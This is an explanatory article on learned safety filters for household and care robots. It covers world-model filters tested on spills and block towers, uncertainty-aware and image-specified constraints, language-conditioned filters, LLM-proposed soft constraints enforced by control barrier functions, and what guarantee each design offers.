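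Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. They deliberately trained a careless controller on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost only one Skittle.

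A well-trained controller lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter. So the filter wasn't preventing spills just by stopping the robot from doing anything.

The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognized the similarity between the bags, but that the world model couldn't predict how the stiffer ones would move. A filter trained on thick tumblers could fail in the same way with thin-stemmed wine glasses.

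### When the world model imagines wrongly

Gaps in a world model's training data can make a safety filter too cautious or too permissive. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on recordings with no right turns, and the filter treated every state that required a right turn as unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show the more dangerous error. Their world model had no training examples of a car entering a certain forbidden area, so it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

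Their solution is to train several predictors of the next state and measure how much they disagree. Predictors trained on many similar situations tend to agree, so strong disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. The failure score becomes min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}, where *u* is the disagreement, ε is the highest disagreement allowed, and κ is a positive scaling factor. A state that looks safe can then count as a failure because the predictions are unreliable.

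In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. Because it was more cautious, the uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and 8% of its runs ended without success or failure, compared with 1%. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 movements that had brought down a real Jenga tower, the tower collapsed less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the plain one.

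*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the robot's caution during the task. The robot compares its predictions with what happens, and when the errors grow, the filter accounts for a wider range of possible states.

This kind of filter would probably stop the robot from pushing a glass into the new rack with spring clips, because nothing in its training looked or moved like that. The robot could then ask the owner what to do.

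### Showing the robot a picture of what to avoid

These filters learn one definition of failure in training, so an owner who wants a different definition needs a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the unwanted result while the robot is in use, and the filter then keeps the robot away from states that resemble it. Training uses randomly chosen images from the world model's recordings, treating each in turn as the result to avoid.

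The difficult part is deciding how closely a state must resemble the user's image to count as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues train a small network to give similar failures a high similarity score, then use a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to choose a threshold. Suppose a person has picked out 99 pairs of images that show the same kind of failure, and the filter should recognize at least 90% of such pairs. The engineer ranks the pairs from most to least similar and takes the score of the 90th as the threshold. If that score is 0.7, any state that scores 0.7 or more against the user's image counts as a failure.

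AnySafe kept a simulated car safe for 92.4% of the starting points from which it could stay safe, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Raising the threshold for "similar" from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5 metres increased the car's average closest approach from 0.38 to 0.48 to 0.57 metres.

In a test of AnySafe on a real robot, a person steered the arm to sweep chocolates around a table, and an image showed where the chocolates must not go. Agrawal and colleagues had also trained filters for several fixed forbidden areas. When the image showed an area between two of these, AnySafe enforced it, but none of the fixed filters detected it.

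This approach suits "tidy" better than "gently", because the owner could photograph a glass sticking out over the edge of the shelf, but no photograph shows that a grip is too strong. Still, the experiments do not show that it works for tidiness. Agrawal and colleagues calculated similarity from the positions of the car or the chocolates, and two shelves can be untidy in the same way with their glasses in different positions. AnySafe is also limited to adapting to images that the world model was trained on.

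### Could a filter learn "too rough"?

Spilled sweets and toppled blocks are hard to predict with equations but easy to recognize. A sensor can measure the force of a grip on a wine glass, and a simple model of the gripper can predict it fairly well, but people disagree about how much force is too much. Success with spills is therefore weak evidence that a filter could learn what counts as "too rough".

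One obstacle is that a robot's camera may not show what the limit depends on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but succeeded every time with an added infrared camera.

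In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera-only world model could detect a spill after it happened, but for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, it had predicted a chance below 20%. A model that also used touch readings made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. A simple classifier that used only colour images labelled 87% of the wax states correctly, but the images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. With infrared images, the reduction was 80%. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the general limit that a filter has to treat a safe and an unsafe state alike if they have the same *z*. A gentle and a crushing grip on a rigid glass could easily share a *z* unless the world model also receives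 force readings.

The labels are a harder problem, because none of these experiments used labels that people disputed. Nakamura and colleagues labelled each picture of the Skittles as a failure or not. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds at 72°C and at more than five grains of rice. AnySafe used graded similarity scores, but a program computed them from positions.

Nakamura and colleagues' training method would also hide a dispute. It penalizes a state labelled safe if ℓ is below a margin δ, and a state labelled unsafe if ℓ is above −δ. Suppose 60% of owners call a 6 N placement safe and 40% call it unsafe, and the two labels are equally common in the data as a whole. For ℓ between −δ and δ, the average penalty is:

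0.6(δ − ℓ) + 0.4(δ + ℓ) = δ − 0.2ℓ

This is lowest at ℓ = δ, a score that would also satisfy the training if all the owners had called the placement safe. The filter would therefore treat a placement that four in ten owners object to the same as one that nobody objects to. An engineer could instead train ℓ to predict the share of owners who object, but that would need a cut-off, as the survey of owners did.

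Other methods of learning safety rules handle differences of degree better. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) asks people which of two runs they prefer and also uses labels of safe or unsafe. The labels supply the cut-off between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone can't. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) assumes that people's choices mix several unknown aims, which is realistic for a household where one person cares about the glasses and another about speed. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person only has to stop the robot when it becomes unsafe. An owner could do this without explaining what "rough" means, though different owners would stop the robot at different points.

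For tasks that depend on force, an engineer can also skip the labels. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes filters for robot-assisted dressing that use learned models of force feedback. Such a filter can learn to predict the force of a movement, then compare it with a limit that a person has chosen.

### Constraints in words

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter trained to take its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". In a simulated task of moving a block, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to 6%.

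The filter responded to the words. In a separate test of the block task, the robot touched an unmentioned object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects new to the filter, these figures were 60% and 52%.

The filter still needed a definition of failure for training, and Tabbara and colleagues used the distance to the named object. They had considered using a VLM's judgement instead, because distance can't represent failures such as putting something heavy on a fragile surface. But they tested eleven VLMs on 250 pictures of failures and 250 harmless ones, and the most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected only 56.4% of the failures. Two other models classified every picture as harmless. An open model detected 85.6% of the failures, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless pictures.

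Google has since replaced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and newer models may do better. But judging whether a motion is "too rough" would probably be harder than this test, which had a clear definition of failure (any disturbance of a named object).

### A care robot that chooses its own soft constraints

A model can also propose limits before a movement starts and leave a fast controller to enforce them. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, built a care robot that works this way. The designers set the hard constraints in advance, such as staying 10 cm away from people while holding a knife. A language model then receives the task, the user's preferences and a map of the people and objects nearby, and proposes soft constraints. For example, if the robot is feeding someone who is watching television, the model may propose that it move slowly and stay out of their line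 of sight.

Each proposed constraint specifies a part of the robot, an object or person, a quantity, a type of rule and a number. The quantity can be a distance, a region, an orientation or a velocity. The model could turn "gently" into a speed limit for setting down a glass, but not into a limit on grip force, because force isn't one of these quantities.

The controller enforces a constraint through a *control barrier function* *h*, which is positive while the robot satisfies the constraint. For the 10 cm rule, *h* is the distance to the person minus 0.1 metres. The controller limits how fast *h* may fall. If *h* may fall by at most 2*h* per second (an invented setting), the robot can approach at up to 0.4 metres per second when it is 30 cm away and 0.1 metres per second at 15 cm, and it has to stop at 10 cm.

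A soft constraint works the same way, except that the controller may exceed it by an amount *s*. The controller chooses the movement that minimises the sum of *s*² and the squared change to the original command. For example, if the robot's skill commands 0.3 metres per second in a single direction and a soft constraint allows 0.1, the controller chooses 0.2, halfway between them. If "gently" were a soft constraint, the robot would therefore be only partly gentle whenever its usual movement was rough.

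Proposing the constraints took about two seconds, but the robot did this only once per skill. The controller took about 0.15 milliseconds per calculation, so it could react while the arm was moving.

Wu and colleagues compared the proposed constraints with those written by three human annotators. Across four care tasks, 86% to 91% of the proposals were valid, and the system found 89% to 95% of the constraints it should have found. These figures assume a perfect map of the scene. In full simulations, the robot met all its constraints 96.1% of the time when feeding somebody who was watching television, but 65.9% of the time when bathing somebody in bed. Perfect perception raised the bed-bathing figure only to 73.5%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

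In the user study, five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario and rated the robot on a seven-point scale for safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction. When the robot fed them at a shared table, they rated it higher on all three with the constraints than without, and the difference was largest for appropriate behaviour. Ratings were also high in a cooking scenario, where the robot turned its knife away as somebody approached, but for safety reasons nobody tried a version without constraints. These ratings are encouraging evidence that people notice and like the adjustments, but the groups were very small and much younger than most people who need this kind of care.

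### Hard rules in logic and preferences in a cost map

Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, propose a similar division for outdoor robots such as drones. The operator's hard rules, such as staying at least a metre from obstacles and leaving the airspace over a pavement within five seconds, become formulas in signal temporal logic. A preference for flying over grass goes into a cost map, which penalises some routes without forbidding them. The planner looks for a route with a low penalty, a program checks it against the formulas, and the planner repairs any part that breaks one. The program keeps checking during the flight.

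A vision-language model labels each pixel of the camera image with probabilities, and the pixel's cost is the average of the labels' costs, weighted by those probabilities. If grass costs 1 and pavement 5, a pixel that is 70% likely to be grass and 30% likely to be pavement costs 2.2. If a tree costs 20, a pixel labelled 95% likely to be grass and 5% likely to be a tree costs only 1.95. If the pixel does show a tree, the planner may choose a flight path through the tree, and the check against the formulas could miss the mistake because it relies on the same image labels.

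Sakano and colleagues have not yet tested their theoretical proposal. They also translate the rules into logic by hand and assume the translations are correct. Still, the division would suit the wine glasses. The 5 N limit and the 3 cm margin from the edge could be formulas, and the owner's wish to group the glasses by size could make the robot favour some places on the shelf.

### What each design guarantees

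All these designs contain some exact mathematics, but it covers different parts of the problem:

| Design | What the mathematics guarantees | What depends on learned models or people |
|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | Nothing formal in practice. A perfect solution would avoid failure only as the world model represents it. | The labels, the classifier, the predictions and the estimate of *V* |
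| AnySafe | The similarity threshold recognizes a chosen share of failures like those used to set it. | Whether similarity matches what the user means, and whether the robot can steer away in time |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Familiar movements seldom count as unfamiliar. | Whether unfamiliar movements raise the alarm, and everything the plain filter depends on |
| Care robot | The controller keeps to the hard constraints if its map is right and a suitable command exists. | Whether the system detects every person and object, and which soft constraints the model proposes |
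| Logic and cost map | A route that passes the check satisfies the formulas according to the image labels. | The labels, and the translation of the rules |

The guarantee for the uncertainty-aware filter limits false alarms in situations like those in the training data, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will detect a new danger.

The care robot's guarantee is the strongest of the five, but it can fail in two ways. Its controller can change the original command only by a fixed amount, so there may be no permitted command that meets every hard constraint. And if the cameras miss a person, the controller can't keep 10 cm away from them.

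A home robot depends less on the model if the model can tighten limits but not loosen them. If the fixed limit is 5 N, a model that recognizes a thin glass could lower it to 3 N. If the model mistook the thin glass for a sturdy one, the 5 N limit would still apply. The robot would need the owner's permission to push a glass into the spring-clip rack with 15 N.

Wu and colleagues' robots also stop when a sensor measures a force above a preset threshold. This check comes after contact has begun, so it can't prevent every injury or broken glass, but it works even when the model is completely wrong about the scene.
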